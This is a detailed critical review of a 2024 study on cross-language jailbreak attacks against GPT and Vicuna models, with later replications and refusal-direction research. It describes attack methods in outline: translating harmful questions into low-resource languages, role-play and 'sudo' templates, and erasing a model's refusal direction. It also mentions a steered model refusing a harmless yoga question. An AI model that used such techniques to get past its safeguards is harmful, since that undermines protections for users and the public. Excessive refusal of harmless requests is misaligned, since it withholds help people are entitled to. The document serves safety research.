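# A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models (Li et al., 2024)

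## What the study tested, and how

Jie Li, Ling Shi and six colleagues from the University of Science and Technology of China and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore posted *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* in January 2024. They translated 365 harmful English questions into eight other languages, gave all nine versions to six language models and counted the unsafe answers. They report that most of the models refuse more reliably in English than in other languages, and that placing role-play text around a question usually weakens refusal further. They also report that extra training on refusals cut one model's rate of unsafe answers by 96.2%.

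Yong, Menghini and Bach, in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), and Deng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), had already got harmful questions past GPT-4 by translating them. Li and colleagues wanted to build the question set automatically and to test open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) alongside OpenAI's. They also thought earlier researchers had said too little about why such attacks work and how to defend against them.

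### Why translation might work at all

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing in many languages, which is how it learns to read and write those languages. They then fine-tune it to follow instructions and add safety training, which uses example answers and human ratings to teach it to refuse requests for things like malware or help with fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. For a prompt P that the model should refuse, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as any attempt to get an on-topic answer to P by sending a modified prompt P′. In a multilingual jailbreak, P′ can simply be P in another language.

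Wei and colleagues propose two reasons why such attacks succeed. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt brings the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse. Jailbreak templates, which are reusable texts such as a role-play set-up into which an attacker inserts a harmful question, mostly exploit this conflict. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can answer some inputs that are far from anything it learned to refuse. Their clearest example is text in Base64, a scheme for writing data as letters and digits, and they also list translation. Deng and colleagues make the same argument about languages, because models become multilingual in pretraining while safety training is mostly in English.

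If a model represents a request for a weapon in much the same way whatever the language, then refusals learned from English examples ought to work in French too. Wei and colleagues note that developers had claimed safety training generalizes across languages. Researchers have to measure how far it does, and for which languages. The English bias has outlasted the models in this study. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 papers and found that researchers still design most alignment methods for English and other well-resourced languages, and that safety learned in English does not transfer reliably. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) contained only English.

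### Nine languages, one of them low-resource

Li and colleagues chose the six official languages of the United Nations (English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian) and added Portuguese, Japanese and Swahili. They describe these by resource level, meaning how much text a language has online. This is usually measured by the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the pretraining data for large models. Deng and colleagues call a language high-resource above 1%, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. They adapted the scheme from *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023), which has a separate "extremely low" group below 0.01%.

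Li and colleagues cite both papers and then misapply the scheme. In describing their dataset they put Arabic in the medium group and Chinese in the low one, and they call all the rest high-resource, which would include Swahili. In their results they call Swahili low-resource. Most likely someone swapped Chinese and Swahili while writing the first passage. The shares that Lai and colleagues list settle the matter:

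| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Level by the thresholds | Level in the dataset description |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.88% | high | high |
| Russian | 5.97% | high | high |
| Chinese | 4.87% | high | **low** |
| Japanese | 4.79% | high | high |
| French | 4.73% | high | high |
| Spanish | 4.47% | high | high |
| Portuguese | 1.15% | high | high |
| Arabic | 0.67% | medium | medium |
| Swahili | 0.0077% | low | **high** |

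The archive's language mix has changed little since then. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) reports shares of 43.37% for English and 0.66% for Arabic in a crawl from early 2025.

The study covers seven high-resource languages, one medium-resource language and one low-resource language, Swahili. This imbalance was partly deliberate, as Li and colleagues limited the number of less-resourced languages because machine translation is less dependable for them. Their findings about low-resource languages therefore rest on Swahili alone. If models do badly in Swahili, the cause might be scarcity of text, but it might also be something particular to Swahili or to the way one translation service handles it.

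### From 745 questions to 365

The study started with 745 English questions from four earlier studies. Li and colleagues don't break the total down, but three of the four sources add up to it exactly: 315 questions from Deng and colleagues, 40 from *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), and 390 from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023). That may be a coincidence, since it leaves no questions from the fourth source. If the set was made up this way, GPT-4 wrote more than half of it, because Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 30 questions for each of 13 scenarios and then reviewed them by hand.

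Li and colleagues sorted the questions into eight categories:

- adult content
- fraud and deception
- government decision-making
- harmful content, such as hate or harassment
- illegal activity
- political campaigning and lobbying
- unlawful practice, which covers unauthorized legal, financial and medical advice
- violations of privacy

The scheme comes from Liu and colleagues, who based theirs on OpenAI's 2023 usage policy. Three of them, Yi Liu, Yaowen Zheng and Yang Liu, also worked on the later study. Because the policy lists what OpenAI forbids its customers to do, the scheme covers some requests that are not necessarily dangerous. One example question in the study asks how big data could improve a political campaign, and another asks for a legal strategy in a custody case. A helpful answer to either can count as a successful attack.

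The translation procedure then runs as follows for each English question *q*:

1. Microsoft's machine translation service translates *q* into one of the eight other languages.
2. The same service translates the result back into English, which gives a second English version, *q*′. This round trip is called back-translation.
3. A small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns *q* and *q*′ into vectors, lists of numbers that point in similar directions when two sentences have similar meanings. The program computes the cosine of the angle between them:

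$$\text{Similarity}(q,q') = \frac{\text{emb}(q)\cdot\text{emb}(q')}{\lVert \text{emb}(q)\rVert\,\lVert \text{emb}(q')\rVert}$$

4. If the score is below 0.85, the program discards the question and goes on to the next one. Otherwise it keeps the translation and tries the next language.
5. A question that passes in all eight languages enters the dataset, in all nine versions.

A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, while unrelated sentences score near 0. Li and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.85 after trying several and asking language experts to judge the filtered sets. They describe it as a compromise between dataset size and accuracy, but do not report how many experts took part or how the experts rated the alternatives.

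Two questions with invented scores, purely for illustration, show how strict the rule is:

| | Chinese | Spanish | French | Arabic | Russian | Portuguese | Japanese | Swahili | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.86 | kept |
| Question B | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.79 | discarded |

Question B does as well as or better than Question A in seven languages, but its Swahili result removes it from the whole dataset, including English. Because each question must pass eight checks, even a good translator loses many questions. If every language had the same pass rate and failures were independent across languages, a pass rate of about 91.5% per language would be enough to reduce 745 questions to 365.

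The rule gives every language the same 365 questions, so a gap in attack rates between Arabic and French can't come from Arabic having more harmful questions. But it favors questions that are easy to translate. Short, literal questions in ordinary vocabulary tend to survive translation into another language and back better than questions with slang, euphemisms or references to a particular culture. The attack rates therefore describe plainly worded questions. It is hard to guess whether this raises or lowers the rates, because a plain question is easier for a model both to recognize as harmful and to answer.

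A second weakness is that the program compares the original English with the back-translated English and never examines the Swahili or the Japanese. The Hugging Face page for the embedding model, *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, lists English as its language, so the model would be unsuitable for checking those translations directly. A translation can read badly in Swahili and still return to good English if the service reverses its own mistakes when translating back. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the harmful part survived. Lemofouet and colleagues describe later work in which composite harms changed meaning in translation.

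Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate their questions and other native speakers check a sample. When they used machine translation instead, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose slightly, from 10.19% to 11.15%. This is some reassurance about Microsoft's translations, though Deng and colleagues used Google's service and a different set of languages.

### The models

Two of the six models are OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both in versions from November 2023. The other four are Vicuna models, open-weight chatbots from the research group LMSYS. Li and colleagues tested Vicuna 1.3, which builds on Meta's first LLaMA model, and Vicuna 1.5, which builds on LLaMA 2, each in two sizes, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

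Li et al. write about "LLaMA" in their abstract and findings, but all of those results come from Vicuna, which LMSYS made by fine-tuning LLaMA on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Deng and colleagues point out that Vicuna had no specific safety tuning, so it learned whatever refusals it makes from ChatGPT's. Meta's own chat model did get safety training. On the English questions that Deng and colleagues used, the 7B model of Vicuna 1.5 gave unsafe answers to about 57%, compared with 0.63% for Meta's chat version of the same LLaMA 2 base. The Vicuna results therefore don't show how well Meta's safety training holds up in Arabic or Swahili, and only two of the study's models can help answer whether deliberate safety training carries over between languages.

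Li and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to 0 for all six models, so the same input yields nearly the same output every time. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, had left the temperature at 1 and asked each question five times. Li and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Tokenizers usually split Arabic or Swahili into more tokens than English, so the same limit allows a shorter answer in those languages.

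### The templates

Li and colleagues gave the models each question in two ways. In the "unintentional" scenario, a term Deng and colleagues had used earlier, the model receives only the translated question. The name reflects the idea that someone who happens to speak Swahili might bypass the safeguards without trying. In the "intentional" scenario, an attacker adds a jailbreak template.

Liu and colleagues had collected 78 templates from a website where people shared them and identified ten patterns, and Li and colleagues picked seven templates with the help of that scheme, looking for the most effective of each kind. All seven ask the model to play a character. They differ in what comes on top:

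| Template | Patterns added to the role play | What the model has to pretend or do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | text continuation | carry on a dialogue between characters |
| 2 | assumed responsibility, simulated jailbreaking | answer as a character free of rules, next to a normal answer |
| 3 | text continuation, research experiment | carry on a story about an experiment |
| 4 | superior model | imitate a special mode with fewer limits, next to a normal answer |
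| 5 | translation | act as a translation program |
| 6 | "sudo" mode | act as a computer console that carries out commands |
| 7 | text continuation | rewrite a fictional reply in a character's voice |

Templates 2 and 4 both ask for two answers, a normal one and an unrestricted one. If the normal answer comes first and runs long, the 512-token limit could cut off the unrestricted answer, which is the one the attacker wants.

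Li and colleagues write the input as [*J*, *T*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*)], where *J* is the template, *x* the question, and *T*<sub>*l*</sub> translation into language *l*. Taken literally, this notation means that only the question was translated and the template stayed in English, so the results with templates concern mixed-language prompts.

### Labels and attack success rate

Li and colleagues gave each answer one of three labels. "Safe" covers refusals and harmless replies. "Unsafe" covers answers in which the model complied with the question and produced harmful or inappropriate content. The third label, which they call "non-compliant" in one place and "invalid" in another, covers irrelevant answers. Wei and colleagues and Deng and colleagues had used similar three-way schemes.

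The attack success rate (ASR) is then a simple proportion. For one model, one language and one template (or none):

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of answers with the label "unsafe"}}{365}$$

If 73 of the 365 answers are unsafe, the ASR is 20%. Invalid answers stay in the denominator, so a model that writes nonsense in some language gets a low ASR there without being safe. When Deng and colleagues tested the 7B model of Vicuna 1.5 in Swahili, 41% of its answers were unsafe, 6% were safe and 53% were invalid, so nearly nine in ten of the valid answers were unsafe.

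Li and colleagues explain how they assigned the labels less clearly than any other part of their method. With 365 questions, nine languages, six models and eight conditions (seven templates and plain translation), the design implies up to 157,680 answers, 19,710 of them from plain translation. They say that three of the authors compared the outputs following an "Open-Coding schema". Open coding is a procedure from qualitative research in which people read through material, develop categories and revise them together. For this procedure they cite Meta's paper on LLaMA, which has nothing to do with open coding. Liu and colleagues give a proper account of how they classified the 78 templates. Three authors classified them independently, met to resolve their differences, revised the categories and classified everything again.

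Li and colleagues report nothing comparable for the answers. They don't say whether people or a program assigned the labels, whether anyone translated the answers into English first, or how often two labellers agreed. If three people split the 157,680 answers and spent half a minute on each, they would each need about 440 hours, so some automation or sampling seems likely. Automation needn't be a problem. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge for their main experiment, but first compared it with human labellers and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Without a similar figure for this study, a gap of a few percentage points between two languages could come from the labelling.

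## How attack success differed by language, question and template

Without a template, English was the safest language for five of the six models. The exception was the 7B model of Vicuna 1.5, which gave slightly fewer unsafe answers in Spanish and French. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 had a high ASR only in Swahili and much the same rate in the other eight languages, while GPT-3.5 and Vicuna 1.5 also did worse in Arabic and Japanese. They published most of these results as a chart. The only full row of figures by language is for Vicuna-7B-v1.5, the model they later fine-tuned:

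| Language | ASR | Unsafe answers out of 365 |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.921 | 336 |
| Arabic | 0.775 | 283 |
| Japanese | 0.674 | 246 |
| Chinese | 0.545 | 199 |
| Portuguese | 0.542 | 198 |
| Russian | 0.540 | 197 |
| English | 0.512 | 187 |
| French | 0.490 | 179 |
| Spanish | 0.474 | 173 |

Six of the nine languages have attack success rates (ASRs) within about seven points of each other. Attacks succeeded on only 12 more questions in Chinese than in English, as one would expect of a high-resource language. Li and colleagues write that ASR is "positively correlated" with resource level, but they must mean the reverse, since the two languages with the least text have the highest rates. But the amount of text doesn't explain the result for Japanese, which has about the same share of Common Crawl as Chinese or French but an ASR 13 points higher than Chinese. Portuguese has a quarter of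 that share and about the same ASR as Chinese.

The two Vicuna 1.3 models were by far the least safe in the study, and the larger was hardly safer than the smaller. In the breakdown by question type, their ASR ranged from 0.65 to 1.00, with a simple average of 0.85 for the 7B model and 0.82 for the 13B. Li and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they describe Vicuna 1.3's ASR as often close to 1 in every language. In version 1.5, the 13B model had a lower ASR than the 7B in most languages, but not in French.

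### GPT-4 in the 2023 studies

The two studies from 2023 found much lower rates for GPT-4. Yong and colleagues took 520 harmful instructions from a standard set called AdvBench, put them into twelve languages with Google Translate and labelled the answers by hand. Deng and colleagues used MultiJail, their own set of 315 questions in English and nine other languages. Both groups tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 without a template. These are the percentages of unsafe answers:

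| Language | AdvBench | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Italian | 0.58 | 2.54 |
| Chinese | 2.69 | 3.49 |
| Arabic | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Thai | 10.38 | 5.08 |
| Bengali | 13.27 | 12.70 |
| Swahili | not tested | 6.35 |
| Javanese | not tested | 11.43 |
| Guarani | 15.96 | not tested |
| Hmong | 28.85 | not tested |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08 | not tested |
| Zulu | 53.08 | not tested |

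Where the languages overlap, the two studies agree fairly well, despite using different questions and translators. The table omits the best-known figure from this research, Yong and colleagues' 79.04%, because it combines four languages. It is the share of requests that GPT-4 complied with in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. The average rate for one of these languages alone was 35%. In Hmong and Guarani, about two thirds of the answers were unclear, often because GPT-4 only identified the language or translated the request.

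Deng and colleagues report that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to produce unsafe answers. The averages were 14.92% against 4.34% for ChatGPT, and 10.16% against 3.60% for GPT-4. *Minionese* (2026), a later benchmark that also covers smaller open-weight models, still cites this ratio as basic evidence for the language gap. But each average covers only three languages, and Bengali's rate of 28.25% greatly raises ChatGPT's low-resource average. Swahili (7.94%) and Javanese (8.57%) had lower rates than Thai (18.10%) and Korean (9.84%), which have far more text online. So Swahili, the only low-resource language that Li and colleagues tested, had one of the lower rates in 2023.

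### The same Vicuna model in two tests

Both Li and colleagues and Deng and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B-v1.5 with plain translations. Neither paper compares the two sets of results, but four languages appear in both. All figures are percentages, and the fourth column leaves the invalid answers out of the denominator:

| Language | MultiJail: unsafe | MultiJail: invalid | MultiJail: unsafe among valid answers | 365-question set: unsafe |
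|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.14 | 5.08 | 60.2 | 51.2 |
| Chinese | 15.24 | 1.90 | 15.5 | 54.5 |
| Arabic | 40.00 | 23.17 | 52.1 | 77.5 |
| Swahili | 40.95 | 53.33 | 87.8 | 92.1 |

Excluding invalid answers shrinks the Swahili gap from 51 points to about four, so labelling may explain it. If Li and colleagues counted rambling or half-relevant Swahili answers as unsafe where the GPT-4 judge in the other study called them invalid, the two groups could have seen much the same behavior. For Arabic, the same correction removes only about a third of the gap.

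Invalid answers do not explain the Chinese result, because almost all of the Chinese answers were valid. Deng and colleagues found Vicuna much safer in Chinese than in English, while Li and colleagues found it about equally unsafe in both. Easier or more harmless questions in the later study are an unlikely explanation, because they should have raised the English rate too, and that rate was lower. The studies also differ in translation (human in one, machine in the other) and in the model, since Li and colleagues used a version of Vicuna adapted to longer inputs. None of these differences clearly explains the 39-point gap between the studies in Chinese.

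### How the choice of questions raises the rate

Averaged over all nine languages, the ASR depended far more on the type of question than on the model:

| Category | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning and lobbying | 97.2% | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Unlawful practice | 72.6% | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| Adult content | 76.5% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| Government decision-making | 63.2% | 68.4% | 83.7% |
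| Illegal activity | 24.7% | 24.9% | 36.7% |
| Violations of privacy | 32.7% | 24.6% | 45.4% |
| Harmful content | 29.7% | 23.0% | 34.9% |
| Fraud and deception | 10.8% | 2.7% | 30.7% |

By this measure, GPT-4 "fails" on 99.2% of the campaigning questions and 2.7% of the fraud questions. The 99.2% probably doesn't reflect a failure of safety training. Any political consultant would answer the category's example question about big data. Forbidding customers from using a model for campaigning is also different from training the model to refuse campaigning questions.

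GPT-4's unweighted average attack success rate across the eight categories is 49%, compared with an average of 5.96% in the nine non-English languages of MultiJail. The 49% is rough because the categories may differ in size, but the same calculation for Vicuna-7B-v1.5 gives 60.4%, very close to the 60.8% calculated from its results by language. Much of the gap between 49% and 6% probably comes from questions that the models had little reason to refuse.

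The mix of question types also hides differences between models. Li and colleagues conclude that without templates GPT-4 was not markedly safer than GPT-3.5, and the plain averages (49% and 51%) support this. Yet GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to a quarter as many fraud questions and did better on harmful content and privacy. This advantage was offset in the average because GPT-4 answered more of the questions about government, campaigning and legal or medical advice.

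Language differences shrink in the same way. If the campaigning questions average 99.2% over nine languages, no single language can be below 92.8%, so success on these questions can vary little by language. Any larger gap has to come from the more clearly harmful categories, but Li and colleagues don't report results by language and category together. The language gap on dangerous requests could therefore be larger than the overall figures suggest.

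### What the templates changed

Adding a template raised the average attack success rate for every model except GPT-4. The less-resourced languages still tended to have higher rates, but Li and colleagues say the differences were not pronounced. Deng and colleagues had seen the same with AIM, a popular English role-play template. With AIM, ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 72.06% in English, 81.90% on average in high-resource languages and 79.37% in low-resource ones. They suggest that the template affects the model's behavior so strongly that the language makes little difference. When they translated the template along with the question, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell from 80.92% with the English template to 58.66%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages, probably because ChatGPT understood the translated template less well.

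To compare templates, Li and colleagues use a second measure, the performance change rate (PCR). It counts safe answers only. If *S* is the number of safe answers, then

$$\text{PCR} = 1 - \frac{S_{\text{with template}}}{S_{\text{without template}}}$$

A PCR of 0 means that the template made no difference, a positive value means fewer safe answers, and a negative value means more. These are their results, with a dash where they give no value:

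| Template | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | Vicuna-13B-v1.3 | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | Vicuna-13B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.957 | 0.275 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.967 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.052 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.842 | – | 0.996 | 0.997 | – | 0.068 |
| 4 | −0.016 | 0.023 | 0.987 | 0.950 | 0.959 | 0.989 |
| 5 | −0.252 | – | 0.754 | 0.897 | 0.568 | 0.966 |
| 6 | 0.667 | 0.151 | 0.351 | −0.310 | 0.757 | 0.960 |
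| 7 | 0.977 | 0.045 | 0.950 | −6.638 | −2.626 | −0.159 |

For GPT-3.5 with template 1, the PCR is 0.957, so the model gave only 4.3% as many safe answers with the template as without it (1 − 0.957 = 0.043). If it had given 180 safe answers without the template, it would have given about 8 with it.

For Vicuna-13B-v1.3 with template 7, the PCR is −6.638, which means the model gave 7.638 times as many safe answers with the template as without it. Safe answers can't exceed 100%, so they made up at most 1/7.638, or about 13%, of the answers without the template. The PCR can't go above 1, its value when a template removes every safe answer, but it can fall far below −1 if the model gave few safe answers without the template and many with it.

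Li and colleagues read a positive PCR as a weaker defense, but the PCR can also be positive when safe answers become invalid rather than unsafe. Suppose a model gives 200 safe, 150 unsafe and 15 invalid answers without a template, and 10 safe, 100 unsafe and 255 invalid answers with one. The PCR is 0.95, which would suggest a much weaker defense, but the ASR falls from 41% to 27%.

GPT-4's five published PCR values are all positive, so it gave fewer safe answers with those templates, but its average ASR did not rise. Some of its refusals seem to have turned into invalid answers, unless the two templates without a published value pulled the average down.

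The PCR for Template 7 is another reason to suspect the labels on Vicuna-7B-v1.5's Swahili answers. A PCR of −2.626 is possible only if at most 27.6% of the model's answers were safe without a template. Its unsafe answers averaged 60.8%, so if Li and colleagues pooled the nine languages when they calculated the PCR, at least 11.6% of all its answers without a template were invalid. In Swahili, where the ASR was 92.1%, at most 7.9% were invalid. It would be surprising if Vicuna wrote relevant answers more often in Swahili than it did on average.

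### Plain translation since 2023

By 2026, plain translation rarely got harmful answers from commercial models. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent MultiJail questions in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu to seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, which developers have since replaced. Every model was safest in English. DeepSeek gave harmful answers 17.4% of the time in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili, and no other model exceeded 10% in any language. Only 47 questions passed the filter for translation quality, so DeepSeek's two rates correspond to about eight and six answers. Across all models, language had no statistically significant effect on harmful answers (p = 0.089).

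Marx and Dunaiski cite a harmful response rate of 83.49% for Swahili in 2023 as evidence that safeguards have improved. But Deng and colleagues got that rate from ChatGPT with the AIM template, so the comparison mixes two conditions. Against the comparable rate of 7.94%, for plain translation, Marx and Dunaiski's results show no fall in Swahili. The evidence for improvement is stronger in Zulu, where Yong and colleagues had measured 53.08% with GPT-4, though on different questions.

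*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes a similarly mismatched comparison. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers to the same prompts in five other languages (9.3%). The paper compares this rate with the 79% from 2023 and attributes the drop to two more years of multilingual safety training, but the 79% was the combined rate for four languages on a different model. The result is therefore better evidence that a safety gap between English and other languages remains than that the gap has shrunk.

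Multi-turn conversations worked much better for Marx and Dunaiski, with harmful response rates of 52.7% to 83.6% in English and 41.8% to 70.9% in Swahili. In these tests, success correlated strongly with translation quality (0.87 to 0.92), and Xhosa and Zulu, which Google translated worst, had the lowest rates. When native speakers took over, success rose by about 12 points in both languages. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. However, human skill may explain much of the gain, because the native speakers could also adapt to the model's replies, and the English rate rose by 15 points in the same comparison even though English needed no translation.

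Developers' own tests provide little information about low-resource languages, which matter most here. *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless response rate of 97.84% on requests that break the rules, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, none of which is a low-resource language.

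### Whether the answers are any use

A high ASR doesn't mean an attacker learns anything. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result, where GPT-4 had complied with 43% of requests. They found the answers mostly vacuous or incoherent, and GPT-4's full responses to a request about bombs contained no actionable information. Yong and colleagues, by contrast, had found many of the answers coherent and harmful in back-translation, though less detailed than those AIM produced in English.

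Souly and colleagues argue that jailbreaks often reduce a model's abilities as well as its refusals. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreak methods to harmful requests on Dolphin, a model with its safety training removed, and to ordinary exam questions on GPT-4o. Neither model had a reason to refuse, so any drop in performance had to come from the jailbreak. The methods that best overcame refusals in other tests tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's exam scores the most.

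StrongREJECT scores range from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) applies this score to plain translations in ten languages. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.026 in English and 0.107 on average in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, instead scored higher in English (0.095) than in those three low-resource languages (0.081). Swahili alone scored above English in both models, but its highest score was only 0.131.

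Li and colleagues judged that Vicuna complied 92.1% of the time in Swahili, but they didn't measure whether its answers were useful. Vicuna handled Swahili poorly in the other test, so many of those answers may have been useless to an attacker.

### Chinese against English

Later work has mostly found models somewhat less safe in Chinese than in English. In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-Max on 32 harmful questions in both languages, asking each question 25 times under each of six prompt conditions. Chinese had the higher ASR in 21 of the 24 comparisons. They call this consistent, but Gemini was less safe in English in two conditions, including the one with their complete template (79.1% against 76.6% in Chinese). The question set is also very small. In the baseline condition, which used none of the template's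 components, GPT-4o had an ASR of 6.6% in Chinese and 0% in English. If it had answered just two of the questions every time in Chinese, that would account for nearly all of the difference.

Huang and colleagues suggest that Chinese internet users have developed euphemisms and coded expressions that safety training misses. That may be true, but it can hardly explain their results, because their Chinese questions were close translations of English ones.

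Templates seem to matter more. With plain translation, Chinese had a higher StrongREJECT score than English on Llama-3.1-8B (0.064 against 0.026) but a lower one on Qwen2.5-32B (0.043 against 0.095). With the AIM template added, Chinese scored higher on both Llama (0.358 against 0.254) and Qwen (0.353 against 0.171). Most of the comparisons by Huang and colleagues also used templates, so their finding may reflect how Chinese questions combine with a template more than the effect of Chinese on its own.

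## What the study found inside the model

To explain why attacks succeed more often in some languages, Li and colleagues examined Vicuna-7B-v1.5, whose behavior varied widely between languages. One analysis estimated which words in a prompt affect the model most, and another plotted how the same questions compare in nine languages.

### Deleting one word at a time

Li and colleagues' first analysis removes one word, runs the model again and measures how much the result changes. *PromptRobust* (2023), a study of how models cope with altered prompts, calls this method "attention by deletion". Li and colleagues call their analysis "attention visualization", which is misleading because they didn't read the model's attention weights. These weights determine, for each token, how much the model draws on the tokens before it, and researchers can read them directly from an open model.

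For a prompt *x* and an expected output *y*, the importance of the *i*-th word is

$$s_i = \left|\,\mathcal{L}[f_\theta(x), y] - \mathcal{L}[f_\theta(\hat{x}^{(i)}), y]\,\right|$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $\hat{x}^{(i)}$ is the prompt without word *i*, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that is low when the model's output fits *y*. A second formula rescales the scores so that the least important word in the prompt gets 0 and the most important gets 1:

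$$\tilde{s}_i = \frac{s_i - \min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j}$$

As an invented example, suppose deleting each of four words changes the loss by 0.02, 0.06, 0.42 and 0.10. The rescaled scores are 0, 0.1, 1 and 0.2. If every change were ten times smaller, the rescaled scores would be the same. The word with the largest change always scores 1, even in a prompt where no deletion makes much difference.

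Because the first formula also takes an absolute value, a word that pushes the model toward refusal can score the same as one that pushes it away from refusal. The meaning of a score depends on *y*, which is the correct label in the classification tasks of *PromptRobust*. A chatbot's answer to an open question has no such label, and Li and colleagues don't say whether they measured the loss against a refusal, a harmful answer or something else.

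### Narrow focus and wide focus

Li and colleagues first compared a question about buying drugs with and without jailbreak templates. Without a template, most of the importance was on a few words, such as "discreetly" and "drugs", and Vicuna refused. With three of the templates, the importance was spread over more words, many of them in the template itself, and Vicuna answered. They conclude that focusing on keywords often leads the model to refuse.

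The reported pattern across languages is the opposite. When Vicuna refused a translated question, importance was spread over many words, and when it answered, importance was concentrated on fewer. Both results appear in the same summary, with no discussion of the conflict.

Both results could hold if what matters is which words are important rather than how many. In the English question the important words were the harmful ones, but in another language they might be harmless. In that case, the width of the model's focus explains nothing by itself. Li and colleagues would need to show that the harmful words lose importance in the languages where attacks succeed.

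Differences in word count make these comparisons even harder. A template adds dozens of words, so importance can spread more widely regardless of what the model does. Swahili often uses one word where English uses several. For example, *ninakupenda* means "I love you", so deleting it removes the meaning of all three English words. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so Li and colleagues used segmentation programs to divide text in those languages into words.

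The evidence also consists of only a few examples. Li and colleagues chose questions whose results differed between languages and give no averages over the dataset, so the examples suggest a hypothesis to test but can't establish a pattern.

### A plot of 252 questions

For the second analysis, Li and colleagues used 28 questions in all nine languages, for a total of 252 inputs. For each input, they computed a gradient at Vicuna's last layer. A gradient is a long list of numbers that normally describes how small changes inside a model would affect its loss. They then reduced each list to two numbers, so that each input became a point on a plane.

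The points fell into two regions, a dense cluster on the left and a looser one on the right. Li and colleagues say that languages with high attack success rates, such as Swahili, Russian and Arabic, had more points on the right, while those with low rates, such as English, Chinese and French, had more on the left.

Russian doesn't fit, because it and Chinese are on opposite sides even though their attack success rates, 0.540 and 0.545, differ by only two questions out of 365. Li and colleagues don't mention Japanese, which had the third-highest rate, or Spanish, which had the lowest. The match therefore consists only of Swahili and Arabic being on the same side. A random choice of three of the six named languages would include both one time in five.

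Li and colleagues had Vicuna's answers to these questions, so they could have tested this better by checking whether the points on the right were the successful attacks. They also plotted only questions from their harmful set. Arabic questions might end up on the right just because they are in Arabic, and ruling this out would require plotting harmless Arabic questions too.

### The refusal direction

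Later researchers made the comparison with harmless prompts the basis of their method. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations. Arditi and colleagues averaged these over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

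$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The resulting direction, *r*, points from typical harmless activations toward typical harmful ones. To test whether *r* helps cause refusal, the researchers erased it, and the models then answered many harmful requests that they had refused before. When the researchers added *r* instead, the models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

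Arditi and colleagues call this the refusal direction, though they note it might instead represent something like "harm" or "danger". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that one direction is enough.

Arditi and colleagues also measured attention weights directly, in a small model, Qwen 1.8B. They studied a nonsense string that makes the model answer harmful requests. The string drew attention away from the request in the eight attention heads (the components that compute these weights) that contributed most to the refusal direction. A random string of the same length had much less effect. Li and colleagues report a similar result for templates, but they did not control for length. The finding from Arditi and colleagues covers one string in one model and has no bearing on translation.

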